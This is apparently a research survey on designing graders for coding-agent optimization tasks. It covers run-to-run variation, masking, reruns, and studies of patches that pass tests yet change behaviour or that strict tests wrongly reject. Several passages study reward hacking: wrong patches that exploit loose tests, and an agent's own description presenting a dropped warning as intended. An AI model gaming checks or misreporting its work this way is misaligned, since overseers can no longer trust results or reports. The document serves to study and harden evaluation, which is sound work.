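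Pina and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that derives simple rules from two recorded traces. They tried it on programs running with and without Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, and it got 16 of 19 possible rules right from at least one pair of traces. A grader can safely use such an algorithm to look for patterns in repeated runs of the original, but shouldn't apply it to the original and the agent's rewrite, because any breakage would become a permitted difference.

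Much of this research aimed at testing security patches, where some change in behaviour is expected. Kravets and Tsafrir, in *Feasibility of Mutable Replay for Automated Regression Testing of Security Updates*, consider replaying a program's execution before and after a patch while tolerating legitimate differences. Maurer and Brumley (2012), in *Tachyon*, treat a patch as safe if the old and new programs behave differently only on attack inputs. An optimization has no comparable inputs on which behaviour should change, so each permitted difference needs its own justification.

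Tucek and colleagues went further by running the shared code only once. Their system splits the execution in two when it reaches a patched function or data that differs, and merges them when their processor states match. All ten of their programs passed. They also examined 240 patches to four server programs and judged that 77% would suit the method.

But it is a poor fit for performance work. The system can't handle changes to data structures, which many optimizations involve. It also adds dummy memory allocations to keep the two versions' memory aligned, so a patch that fixes a memory leak still leaks in a merged run. A grader therefore couldn't use these runs to compare memory use.

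### Comparing the original with itself

The grader can find the remaining variation by comparing two runs of the original code. Any difference between them comes from something other than the agent's patch.

*Diffy* (2015), from X (then Twitter), describes a tool that separates run-to-run variation from real change in web services. Diffy sends every request to a candidate copy of the service running the new code, and to a primary and a secondary copy running the old code. It compares the candidate's replies with the primary's, and the primary's with the secondary's.

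Diffy uses the second comparison by counting disagreements across all requests. It ignores a field if the candidate disagrees with the primary about as often as the secondary does. The simplest alternative, ignoring a field only on requests where the two old copies disagree, would cause false alarms. The announcement gives the example of a reply that contains a random true-or-false value. The old copies agree on half of all requests, and on half of those the candidate has the other value, so 25% of requests would cause a false alarm.

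Comparing these rates can miss a real change. If the original code returns true or false at random and a rewrite always returns true, the primary's output differs from the rewrite's half the time. Two runs of the original code differ just as often, so the rates match. A refinement check similarly misses a function that stops shuffling.

The method also needs a lot of data. If two runs of the original disagree on a field 10% of the time, the difference between two measured disagreement rates over 50 inputs has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 / 50} = 0.06$, treating the rates as independent. A rewrite that raised the disagreement to 20% would still be within two standard errors. Over 10,000 requests, the standard error is about 0.004, and the same change would be obvious. Diffy can use a busy service's traffic, but a grader with 50 inputs has to run each one many times.

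Self-comparison can also miss an unstable field. With 20 self-comparisons, the probability of missing a field that varies in 10% of runs is $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. Reducing that to 1% takes 44 comparisons, or about 4,600 if the field varies in only 0.1% of runs, so most of the rare accidents behind the 39% figure will remain.

The runs that compare the original code with itself should cover the conditions that can change between real runs. If they all happen within a minute on one machine, dates and machine names look stable. Running the original in the container built for the rewrite also helps, because a difference between the two containers would recur on every run and look like a change in the code.

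### Masking and normalization

Once the grader has found an unstable field, it can *mask* the field (leave it out of the comparison) or *normalize* it (convert both values to a standard form before comparing them). Diferencia, another tool for comparing web services, masks fields automatically. Its example is a service that returns the current time, so two correct copies fail a direct comparison. Diferencia sends the request to two copies of the old service, detects the values that differ between them, and removes those values before comparing the old service with the new one.

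Masking a field also hides any real change in it. Pina and colleagues' algorithm for aligning traces treats two writes to the same file as equal if they have the same size, whatever they contain. That is sensible for aligning traces that include the current time, but a grader that checked the price file this way would accept a price of 91.99 in place of 19.99.

A narrower treatment usually exists:

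| Unstable detail | Broad mask | Real change that it hides | Narrower treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp on each log line | ignore the log | missing error messages | check that the time falls within the run, then replace it with fixed text |
| Order of currency codes | ignore the order of all output | shuffled rows in the price table | sort only the list of codes |
| Random request number | delete the number | a reply logged against the wrong request | renumber requests in order of first appearance |
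| Name of a temporary file | ignore the temporary directory | files left behind | rename the files, then compare their number and contents |

Renumbering works because it keeps the connections between lines. If the ID 8f3 appears on both a request and its reply, both occurrences become "request 1", so a reply attached to the wrong request still causes a mismatch.

For each mask, the maintainer should record the field, why it varies and which self-comparison showed the variation. They can then deliberately change something just outside the mask and confirm that the grader still rejects the result. They should set the masks before the agent's rewrite arrives, for the same reason that the rest of the specification should stay fixed.

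### Rerunning every difference

Rare run-to-run differences will still get through, so the grader should rerun both versions whenever they behave differently. Each rerun needs a clean starting state, because a file left over from the first run could change the result. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) discards a test if the difference disappears on the second run.

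If an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening once, it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening twice in a row. Over 500 comparisons, a single rerun cuts the rejection rate for an unchanged program from 39% to 0.05%. But a rule that requires a difference to recur also discards intermittent bugs, such as a rewrite whose threads occasionally overwrite each other's results. The table gives the chance of rejection in three separate cases, assuming that runs are independent:

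| Rule for rejecting | Unchanged program, 500 comparisons, 0.1% accidents | Unchanged program, one field that varies in 10% of runs, 50 inputs | Broken rewrite, wrong in 5% of runs, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 39% | 99.5% | 92% |
| Difference recurs on one rerun | 0.05% | 39% | 12% |
| Difference recurs on two reruns | below 0.0001% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

If the self-comparisons miss a single unstable field, the false-alarm rate rises back to 39%, even with a rerun. A second rerun reduces the false alarms from that field but leaves almost no chance of catching the broken rewrite.

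When a difference doesn't recur, it is better to run both versions many more times on that input and compare how often each gives an unusual result. In 200 runs each, a rewrite that fails 5% of the time would fail about ten times, while a stable original would never fail. The extra runs add little computation if differences are rare. If each evaluation makes 500 comparisons, and each comparison has a 0.1% chance of an accidental difference, an unchanged program would show one such difference every two evaluations on average.

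## How much hidden breakage a wider comparison finds

A difference that persists across reruns almost certainly comes from the patch. Several recent studies searched for such differences in code that had already passed its tests and found many, although only a minority were clearly harmful.

### Bug fixes that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from Python projects. In each task, an agent reads an issue description, such as a bug report, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests to decide whether the patch resolved the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from the tools CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

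Wang and colleagues began with existing tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each repository, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed, not counting failures over coding style. One of these patches made the web framework Django encode session data in a form that its own decoding function couldn't read.

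SWE-fficiency has a narrower gap of the same kind. If an agent edits code that the expert patch did not change, it may break something that none of the selected tests cover.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find breakage that the developers' tests miss. It prompts a language model to write a test that passes with the expert patch and fails with the tool's patch, or the reverse. The model targets functions that lead to the modified code and that the developers' tests call directly, because developers usually have definite expectations about those functions. PatchDiff runs each new test 20 times with each patch and keeps the tests that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

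That rule is a little loose, because a test that fails at random in 3% of runs, whichever patch is in place, would satisfy it about half the time. But such a test would also have to show a difference by chance in its initial run, so probably few got through.

PatchDiff found a difference from the expert patch in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of those 260, 215 had passed all the developers' tests. Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of the 260 by hand:

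| Verdict | Patches | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly incorrect | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches resolved the issue but broke something else. Six fixed only part of the problem, three made unnecessary changes that altered behaviour, and two contained plain coding errors. Half of the 22 had passed every developer test.

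One of the patches that broke something else was for sympy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation turned off, sympy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The expert repaired the check. CodeStory's patch skipped the check in that mode, so sympy began to accept points with imaginary coordinates. A grader that compares exceptions would catch this only if one of its inputs had an imaginary coordinate.

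Two of the four correct patches differed from the expert patch only because the expert patch included a change unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used an illegitimate input, which a specification would exclude from $D$.

In the 51 undecided cases, the issue description didn't cover the behaviour that differed. In one case, saving a figure in the plotting library matplotlib failed because the figure contained a canvas object that Python couldn't save. CodeStory's patch left the canvas empty after loading, whereas the expert's patch kept it available. Nobody had written down whether users needed the canvas at that point.

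Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are incorrect, by applying the 28.6% to all 260 divergent patches and adding 23 that only the developers' tests had caught. The abstract says this inflates the tools' success rates by 6.2 percentage points, while the body of the paper gives 6.4. The 6.4 figure fits the other numbers, since the tools passed 58.5% of tasks on average and 11.0% of that is 6.4.

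The 11.0% estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. The share of divergent patches that are incorrect also has a sampling margin of error of about nine percentage points, and PatchDiff may have missed some differences.

Kachroo and colleagues found a similar rate of divergence with another agent and another method. They took 331 patches that mini-SWE-agent had written with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and that passed all their tests. FEAgent predicted that 109 of them would behave differently from the expert patch. The researchers used its reasoning to build an input for each one and ran both versions on it. This confirmed 94 differences, or 28.4% of the 331. Another 14 didn't reproduce, in some cases because other code compensated for the change, and one test was inconclusive.

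Kachroo and colleagues didn't run the same check on the 222 patches that FEAgent hadn't flagged, so 28.4% is a minimum for divergence from the expert patches. They also didn't judge whether the 94 patches were wrong, so the figure isn't an estimate of breakage. They say that differing from the expert patch doesn't show that a patch fails to do what the issue asked.

One of their cases shows a difference that comparing return values can't find. Two versions of a Django function both return nothing, but the expert's version clears a cache completely, while the agent's clears it only for the default database. To detect this, a grader would have to record the effect on the cache and use an input that reaches the call that clears it. The function makes that call only if the record to be renamed exists and Django saves it successfully.

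### Rewrites that should change nothing

Two reasonable bug fixes can differ in details that nobody specified. This accounts for many of the undecided cases, and it makes the rates from SWE-bench Verified a poor estimate for tasks that speed up code, where the agent should preserve the original code's behaviour.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) studied rewrites meant to preserve behaviour. They took 364 short Python programs from the HumanEval, MBPP and APPS collections and asked six language models to make each program faster and, separately, simpler. They told the models to return the original if they couldn't change it safely. Of the 4,368 resulting rewrites, 3,538 ran without compilation errors or timeouts.

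They compared each rewrite with its original by *differential fuzzing*, which means running both on a large number of automatically generated inputs. Each function received 2,000 inputs and each complete program 1,000. A single difference in output made the rewrite non-equivalent. The table gives the percentage of non-equivalent rewrites:

| Model | Faster: HumanEval | Faster: MBPP | Faster: APPS | Simpler: HumanEval | Simpler: MBPP | Simpler: APPS | Overall |
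|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 27 | 51 | 42 | 24 | 36 | 40 | 35 |
| StarChat2 | 32 | 32 | 35 | 26 | 33 | 46 | 34 |
| CodeLlama | 31 | 23 | 16 | 33 | 24 | 27 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 18 | 18 | 28 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22 |
| Olmo-3 | 14 | 9 | 28 | 19 | 13 | 44 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 27 | 29 | 9 | 16 | 20 | 19 |

Optimization and simplification changed behaviour equally often on average, at about 26% each, but the pattern varied by model. GPT-4o changed behaviour more often when optimizing in all three collections, while Olmo-3 changed it more often when simplifying. All six models are much weaker than the agents developers use in late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would change behaviour.

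The comparison with existing tests is more useful for designing a grader. Of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites, 202 (21.65%) passed every test that came with the problem. The APPS tests missed a slightly larger share of these rewrites than the HumanEval tests did, even though APPS has about 21 tests per problem and HumanEval has about 8. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests run the same paths through the code.

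A grader's maintainer needs a slightly different number, the share of test-passing rewrites that behave differently. If every rewrite that passed the fuzzing also passed the existing tests, that share is 202 out of 2,807, or 7.2%. This is about a quarter of the rate for bug fixes, even with weak models. But these are small, self-contained programs, and the fuzzer compared only their outputs, so it didn't check for differences in warnings, side effects or memory use.

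### Intended and unintended differences

Pradel's tool Testora checks pull requests to four Python libraries (keras, marshmallow, pandas and scipy) for unintended changes. A language model writes up to 40 tests for each pull request. Testora runs them before and after the change and compares everything they print, including exception details. It found a difference in 100 of 525 pull requests (19%), with none in keras and 57 in scipy.

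Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand and found that the developers had intended 139 of them. Only 25, or 15%, were unintended.

To separate the two groups automatically, Testora gives a language model the pull request's title, description and discussion and asks it five questions. Is the difference noteworthy, or just a change of wording or formatting? Could randomness explain it? Does the test use only public functions? Does it pass them legal inputs? Does the difference match what the developer intended? Testora reports a difference as unintended only if all five answers support that.

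This has a *precision* of 58% (58% of the reported differences were unintended) and a *recall* of 60% (it reported 60% of the unintended differences). On the 164 labelled differences, that comes to about 26 reports, of which 15 were right, with 10 unintended changes missed. Reporting every difference would have found all 25 unintended changes, but with a precision of 15%. Asking only whether the change was intended gave 24% precision and 91% recall.

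A speed grader gains nothing from the last of the five questions, because the agent is never asked to change behaviour. It also shouldn't rely on the agent's own description of the patch, which could present a dropped warning as deliberate. The questions about randomness and legal inputs could still remove some irrelevant differences. The noteworthiness question is riskier, because a change in a warning or error message counts as minor under it.

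Across all of Pradel's testing, Testora found 30 pull requests with unintended changes. Eleven accidentally fixed bugs, and the other 19 introduced bugs that the developers merged without noticing. Pradel reported the 13 that were still present, and the developers confirmed ten.

Nine of the 30 pull requests were performance work, the closest match here to a code-improvement task. Four introduced a bug. In keras, for example, a faster function that checks whether the right answer is among a model's top predictions began to treat missing values as high probabilities. The other five fixed a bug, although one was a copy of another for an older release. One faster pandas function stopped crashing on a column with empty values.

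Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, and Testora's classifier had already filtered them. Still, the even split suggests that an unintended difference in optimized code can easily be an improvement. A grader that requires the original code's behaviour would reject unintended bug fixes as well as new bugs.

### More inputs or more observables

These studies all widen the comparison, but mainly by adding inputs:

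| Study | Inputs | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | new tests from a language model | whatever the new tests assert |
| Kachroo and colleagues | one input for each predicted difference | return values, exceptions, changes to arguments and side effects |
| Dristi and Dwyer | 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs | output |
| Pradel | up to 40 new tests per pull request | printed output and exceptions |

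The sympy error, the keras error and the 202 rewrites that passed existing tests all changed an output or an exception, so ordinary comparators would have caught them on an input that exposed the change. FEAgent also compares side effects, but its total of 94 combines all the observables. None of the four studies holds the inputs fixed and adds observables one at a time, so we can't tell from their rates how much a grader would gain by comparing logs, warnings or system calls as well.

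Older experiments in software testing come closer to doing this. *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Spectra Differences and Regression Faults* (Harrold, Rothermel and colleagues, 2000) compared nine *spectra*, which are records of different aspects of a program's run. One spectrum is the output. Others record which branches ran, how many times each branch ran, or every statement in the order it ran.

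The experiments used two sets of C programs. The Siemens set has seven small programs with 88 faulty versions, into which researchers deliberately inserted errors. The other set is Space, a program of 6,218 executable lines written for the European Space Agency, with 20 faulty versions that contain real errors from its development. Running the correct and faulty versions on the same inputs gave 245,087 comparisons for the Siemens programs and 271,700 for Space.

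For each spectrum $S$, let $F$ be the inputs on which the faulty version fails and $R_S$ the inputs on which the spectrum differs between the two versions. The experiment measures

$$\text{unsafety} = \frac{|F \setminus R_S|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{imprecision} = \frac{|R_S \setminus F|}{|R_S|}$$

where $F \setminus R_S$ means the inputs in $F$ but not in $R_S$. Unsafety is the share of failures that the spectrum misses. Imprecision is the share of its alarms that occur on inputs where the program didn't fail. The totals that Harrold and colleagues report give these percentages:

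| What the spectrum records | Siemens: unsafety | Siemens: imprecision | Space: unsafety | Space: imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each branch ran | 23.1% | 41.1% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| How often each branch ran | 5.8% | 57.6% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| How often each assigned value reached each later use | 5.5% | 81.1% | not measured | not measured |
| Every statement, in order | 0% | 93.8% | 0% | 76.5% |

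Counting how many times each branch ran, instead of noting only whether it ran, cut the missed failures by two thirds or more but raised the imprecision. Recording every statement missed no failures, but most of its alarms came from inputs on which the output was still right. Harrold and colleagues also give medians across the faulty versions, so that a few versions with many alarms don't dominate. The median imprecision of the full statement record was 95% on the Siemens programs and 91% on Space. The medians for the other spectra were between 3% and 17% on the Siemens programs and zero on Space.

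More detail didn't always change the result. Recording the complete path through the program captures more than counting branches, but it flagged only seven more inputs out of 245,087 on the Siemens programs and exactly the same inputs on Space. A maintainer considering a more detailed observable should therefore check whether it ever gives a different result from the simpler one.

The experiment defines a failure as a difference in output, which limits how far these numbers apply to a grader. Comparing outputs is perfect by definition, and no other spectrum gets credit for detecting damage that the output doesn't show. A deleted log line or a skipped disk write would not count as a failure unless it also changed the output.

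The experiment also contains no harmless rewrites. Every version had a fault, so even an alarm on an input with the right output pointed to a broken program. The 93.8% is therefore not a false-alarm rate for a grader. The false-alarm rate for comparing a full record of statements would probably be higher, since almost any optimization changes that record.

Experiments on graphical interfaces varied the comparison more directly. In software testing, a *test oracle* is the mechanism that determines whether a program ran correctly. A grader's observation set and comparators serve the same purpose. When a test fills in a form, a simple oracle might check one text box at the end, while a detailed one might check the whole window after every click.

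Memon, Banerjee and Nagarajan (2003), in *What Test Oracle Should I Use for Effective GUI Testing?*, inserted faults into several programs to create 100 faulty versions of each, then ran 600 test cases on every version with each of 11 oracles. The more detailed oracles revealed faults earlier and needed fewer test cases to find a large number of them, but each test case used more resources. Xie and Memon (2007), in *Designing and comparing automated test oracles for GUI-based software applications*, also report that the choice of oracle significantly affects how well a test case detects faults and how many resources it uses.

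These results are good evidence that extra observables can find faults that the same inputs would otherwise miss. That matters for a speed grader whose workloads take minutes to run, because recording more during one run may take less time than adding another. But an experiment on faulty versions measures only fault detection, and a maintainer also needs to know how often the detailed oracle would reject a harmless change.

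### What a difference is worth as evidence

A difference is strong evidence of breakage only if harmful rewrites show it much more often than acceptable ones do. Let $H$ mean that a rewrite is harmful and $d$ that a particular observable differs. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(H \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(d \mid H)\,P(H) + P(d \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose that 10% of the rewrites that pass the tests are harmful. The rates in this table are invented to show how the formula works:

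| Observable that differs | Differs in harmful rewrites | Differs in acceptable rewrites | Chance that a rewrite with this difference is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return value | 60% | 2% | 77% |
| Number of log lines | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Record of every statement | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Comparing the record of statements detects every harmful rewrite, but a difference is useless as evidence because it does not change the probability that a rewrite is harmful. Comparing the number of log lines is only slightly better in this example.

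These studies have no measured rates to replace the invented ones for logs, warnings or system calls. For output and exceptions, they provide two figures that can serve as rough guides. At least 29% of the divergent bug fixes in PatchDiff's sample were wrong, and 15% of Testora's labelled differences were unintended, though some of the unintended changes were improvements. Both figures come from work in which developers wanted behaviour to change, so a difference in a speed task should be more suspicious.

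A speed grader can reject a rewrite that returns a different value on an admissible input without proof that the change is harmful. The original program settles most of the questions that the issue descriptions left open, and nobody asked the agent to change what it returns. An agent will sometimes lose its reward for accidentally fixing a bug, so it helps to record these cases and let the maintainer correct the original.

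That argument is weaker for log lines or the number of network calls, because a request for speed often implies that they will change. For these behaviours, the maintainer can estimate the missing rates by labelling a random sample of test-passing rewrites, including some that show no difference. Wang and colleagues couldn't decide two thirds of their cases from the repository and the issue alone, so the labellers should be able to ask someone who uses the program.

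## How often strict checks reject correct work

Measuring false alarms requires programs known to be acceptable. Programming contests have thousands, because the organizers have already marked each submission right or wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such submissions to build a set of problems for training models to write fast code. They started with 12,275 problems from DeepMind's Code Contests collection, kept those with both correct and incorrect Python solutions, and reran the solutions to confirm the labels. That left 3,928 problems.

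The tests that came with the problems accepted too many wrong solutions (false positives). In a random sample of 300 problems, 257 had newly generated tests to compare with. On 81 of those (32%), the original tests had a false-positive rate above 5%.

To strengthen the tests, a language model wrote small programs that generate inputs, and the human solutions supplied the expected outputs. A set of 15 inputs was kept only if at least two verified solutions gave identical outputs for all of them. This produced 430,215 new correctness tests, or about 110 per problem.

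Some solutions previously confirmed as correct then failed the new tests. Chambon and colleagues give several reasons:

- The input was so large that a correct solution ran out of time.
- The input broke a constraint of the problem that the generator had missed.
- The problem allowed several right answers, and the test accepted only one.
- The solution had been wrong all along, and the old tests hadn't caught it.

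Only the last is a success for the new tests. The other three are false alarms, and each corresponds to a part of the specification $\Sigma$: the time limits in $\tau$, the admissible inputs in $D$ and the comparators in $O$. Requiring two solutions to agree doesn't prevent false alarms from the comparators. If a problem asks for any shortest route and two programs happen to choose the same one, a program that chooses another route of equal length will fail.

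Chambon and colleagues dropped a generated test if more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer. They capped how many of a problem's tests could be removed this way. They then dropped the whole problem if the remaining tests rejected more than 25% of its correct solutions or accepted too many wrong ones. Generating and filtering the tests cut the number of problems from 3,928 to 3,061.

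A 25% limit is generous because a problem could stay in the set while its new tests rejected up to a quarter of the solutions that had passed every earlier check. The pipeline removes those solutions from the correct pool. Some were surely wrong, but it is unclear how many were right, because the researchers set the thresholds by studying small samples of problems. A limit low enough to remove every problem on which the new tests reject many solutions would leave mostly easy problems whose original tests were already adequate.

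The timeout threshold was raised from 20% to 90% for the tests that measure speed, because a timeout there usually means the program is slow. A code-improvement grader can similarly compare behaviour on small inputs and measure time on large ones.

The researchers observed that models trained for speed learned to drop class wrappers and other interface structure that takes time to run. A harness that calls a solution through its class would reject such a program even when its answers are right, so they compared printed output instead. Rejecting the program would be a false alarm in a contest, but in a repository, removing the class could break other code that uses it.

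### Tests written for one fix

A further problem with repository tests is that the person who writes them usually has the fix already. SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark in which PatchDiff found wrong patches that pass, also has tests that reject correct ones. OpenAI published an audit of such tests in February 2026. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that the audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject functionally correct submissions.

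Those 138 tasks were selected from the 500 because a model kept failing them. A test that rejects correct patches causes such failures, so the selection will include many of these tests. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, would be faulty.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of fault in the audited tests. *Narrow* tests enforce details of one implementation, and *wide* tests check functionality that the problem statement doesn't mention. Aggarwal and Hu give an example of each from the web framework Django.

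In the narrow case, the task in the issue is to stop a date widget from crashing when a request contains a very large year, month or day. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", a value not mentioned in the issue. The widget already returns other invalid dates unchanged. A patch that extends this behaviour to very large numbers prevents the crash but fails the test.

In the wide case, the issue asks for a template filter to join an ordinary string to a *lazy* string, whose text Django computes only when needed. The test also requires that two lazy integers can be added, so a patch that fixes only the filter does what the issue asks but fails the test.

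SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, has similar problems. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes. Another group revised 102 of these tasks, 75 of them because the tests required specific strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task left open. A grader's comparators would also have to handle these details.

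### Regrading rejected patches

An audit identifies suspicious tests but doesn't show how many correct patches they rejected. Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure this by loosening the tests and regrading old patches. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's issue and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The method flagged a task only if both models judged that some correct fix would fail. On 206 tasks with known answers, it flagged 100 of the 112 with overly strict tests and 4 of the 94 with sound tests. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%).

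The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests of the 108 flagged tasks that had suitable failed patches. These 2,186 patches came from the 30 best public submissions and had failed only the tests for the fix. A loosened version counted only if the unfixed program still failed it and the reference patch and previously passing patches still passed. The model produced such versions for 93 tasks and declined the other 15 because it judged that their tests matched the issue. The researchers reran the patches for the 93 tasks and counted those for the other 15 as still failing.

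Loosening any test will let more patches through, so they also told the model to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged.

| | Flagged by both judges | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 79 |
| Tasks with a valid loosened version | 93 | 76 |
| Patches that had failed | 2,186 | 417 |
| Patches that pass the loosened tests | 1,331 (61%) | 120 (29%) |
| Tasks on which no patch changes from fail to pass | 22 | 60 |

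Five tasks account for 96 of the 120 passes in the comparison group. In four of those five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fix the reported case but miss a related one, so the original tests correctly rejected them. The researchers inspected only a few of the 1,331, so some of those may be wrong in the same way.

The 61% also covers only the flagged tasks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate for the whole benchmark. The published results of the 30 submissions allow a rough estimate of that rate. The submissions made 15,000 attempts in total, of which 11,162 passed and 3,838 failed. The 1,331 patches are 35% of the failures. If all 1,331 were correct, and so were all the patches that originally passed, the tests rejected about 11% of the correct patches. Neither assumption is quite true, so the 11% is approximate. The same 1,331 patches give 61%, 35% or 11% depending on the denominator,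 and only the 11% estimates how likely the tests are to reject a correct patch.

Two of the regraded tasks show how a comparator or an input can make a test reject a correct patch. One task was to restore the maximum length of a login form's username field in the HTML. The test required the stored value to be the integer 255, but some patches stored the string "255", which produces the same HTML. When the test compares the HTML instead, 22 of the 23 regraded patches pass.

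The other task concerned a field that holds JSON, a text format for data. One test case displayed a value that can't be stored as JSON. With that case removed, all 20 regraded patches pass. In the specification's terms, the first test has the wrong comparator and the second has an input outside $D$.

### Checking effects instead of mechanisms

Tests can raise fewer false alarms without missing more breakage. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of security tests on the same code. They removed a feature from a real repository and had agents write it again, without telling them that it had once contained a security hole. Developers had written one set of tests when they repaired the hole. An AI system planned attacks on the feature and wrote the other set to check that each attack has no effect.

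The researchers ran both sets on 2,450 solutions to 347 tasks. The feature worked in every solution. The two sets agreed on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers treated their shared verdicts as correct. For the other 179, they ran an attack against each solution and checked the rulings by hand.

| | Developers' tests | Attack-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected, out of 1,815 | 98.3% | 98.6% |
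| Secure solutions rejected, out of 635 | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Wrong rejections due to a detail of the historical fix | 68 | 4 |
| Tasks with every secure solution rejected, out of 183 | 33 | 4 |

Both false-alarm rates may be a little too low, because a secure solution that both sets reject counts as vulnerable.

Most of the false alarms from the developers' tests came from those tied to the developers' own fix for the vulnerability. A site can stop an unauthorized visitor by refusing the request or by redirecting it, and a test that requires a refusal will reject a safe redirect. The attack-based tests accept either. Among the developers' tests, those that checked the result of the historical fix rejected 20.7% of secure solutions, while those that checked the effect of an attack rejected 12.0%.

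This is consistent with the proof that a finer observation set can't remove a false alarm, because neither set of tests is finer than the other. The attack-based tests contain about three times as many cases but compare fewer incidental details. In a code-improvement grader, the closest equivalent of a test tied to one fix is a mock check on the order of internal calls. These results suggest that checking the outcome instead need not reduce detection much.

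### Loose and strict tests in training data

The task collections that researchers use for training have both faults. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined three public collections of bug-fixing tasks. They kept 17,861 tasks whose tests fail on the faulty program and pass with the reference patch, which is the standard check. An AI agent that could see the reference patch and run code then examined each task. It tested suspected faults by writing patches and scoring them.

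It judged that 5,351 tasks (30.0%) had tests so loose that a plausible wrong patch earned the full reward. Another 4,028 (22.6%) had tests that were too restrictive or that checked the wrong thing. The published totals combine the last two faults, so 22.6% is an upper limit for overly restrictive tests in this category.

A further 1,233 tasks (6.9%) had sound tests that required something the issue never mentioned. Liu and colleagues repaired these by adding the requirement to the issue. This prevents the tests from rejecting correct work without making them less strict, since the agent now knows what they will check. A code-improvement grader could also tell the agent which observable behaviours are binding, although the agent would then know which ones are not binding.

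Of the 5,351 tasks with loose tests, 4,909 were given stricter ones. The reference patch had to pass the new tests, and each new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows why those conditions are necessary. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 look for wrong patches that passed the tests, and it found them on 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan then had the same model write tests to block wrong patches. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Six that Rajan examined closely had plain mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. The tests covered only 11 tasks, and a current model may well do better than the older one used here.

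Having another model review the tests didn't solve the problem. An AI judge decided whether each new test rejected the wrong patch it targeted. Running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's approvals, and the judge was right in 31. In 14 of the others, the test rejected the reference patch, and in the remaining 16 it accepted both the reference patch and the wrong one.

Running every new check on the reference patch is easy and removes the worst tests, but it can't reveal narrow tests, which the reference patch passes by design. To find those, the grader's maintainer needs several correct rewrites that work in different ways. If a new check rejects one of them, the maintainer can look at what differs and decide whether it matters.

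### Harmless differences from the original

Rajan also audited the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The tasks come from SWE-smith, a collection made by inserting bugs into working programs, so the reference fix is the original code. The comparison is therefore unusually close to what a code-improvement grader does, except that the agents never saw the original and had to reconstruct its behaviour from a description of the bug.

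The audit compared 873 test-passing patches with the original on 6 to 12 inputs each. All of the patches differed from the original in their text. On at least one input, 530 (60.7%) gave a different result. In 169 (19.4%), this happened on an input that the issue described, and an AI reviewer sorted those differences:

| Verdict | Patches | Share of the 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fix | 60 | 36% |
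| Harmless, such as a different order, format or random draw | 91 | 54% |
| Unclear | 18 | 11% |

A grader that required identical results on these inputs would have rejected 91 harmless patches along with 60 wrong ones. Comparators that ignore irrelevant differences in order or formatting should prevent many of those false rejections.

The split between the two groups is uncertain because no person labelled the cases. A second model agreed with 56 of the 60 "wrong" verdicts but classified 32 more patches as wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the original code did. That is an advantage in a bug fix, but a speed grader would still treat it as an unrequested change.

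### Applying the rates to optimization

Except for the contest problems, these studies cover tasks in which an agent repairs or adds behaviour. Their rates don't transfer directly to tasks that make code faster, where the rate could be lower or higher.

Strict checks on return values probably reject correct work less often in optimization tasks, because the original program already defines behaviour that an issue can leave unspecified, such as what the date widget should return.

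Tests that check internal details probably reject correct optimizations more often than correct bug fixes. A small bug fix may leave most of a function unchanged, while an optimization often replaces its algorithm or data structure. That can change the private functions, intermediate values and internal calls that these tests check.

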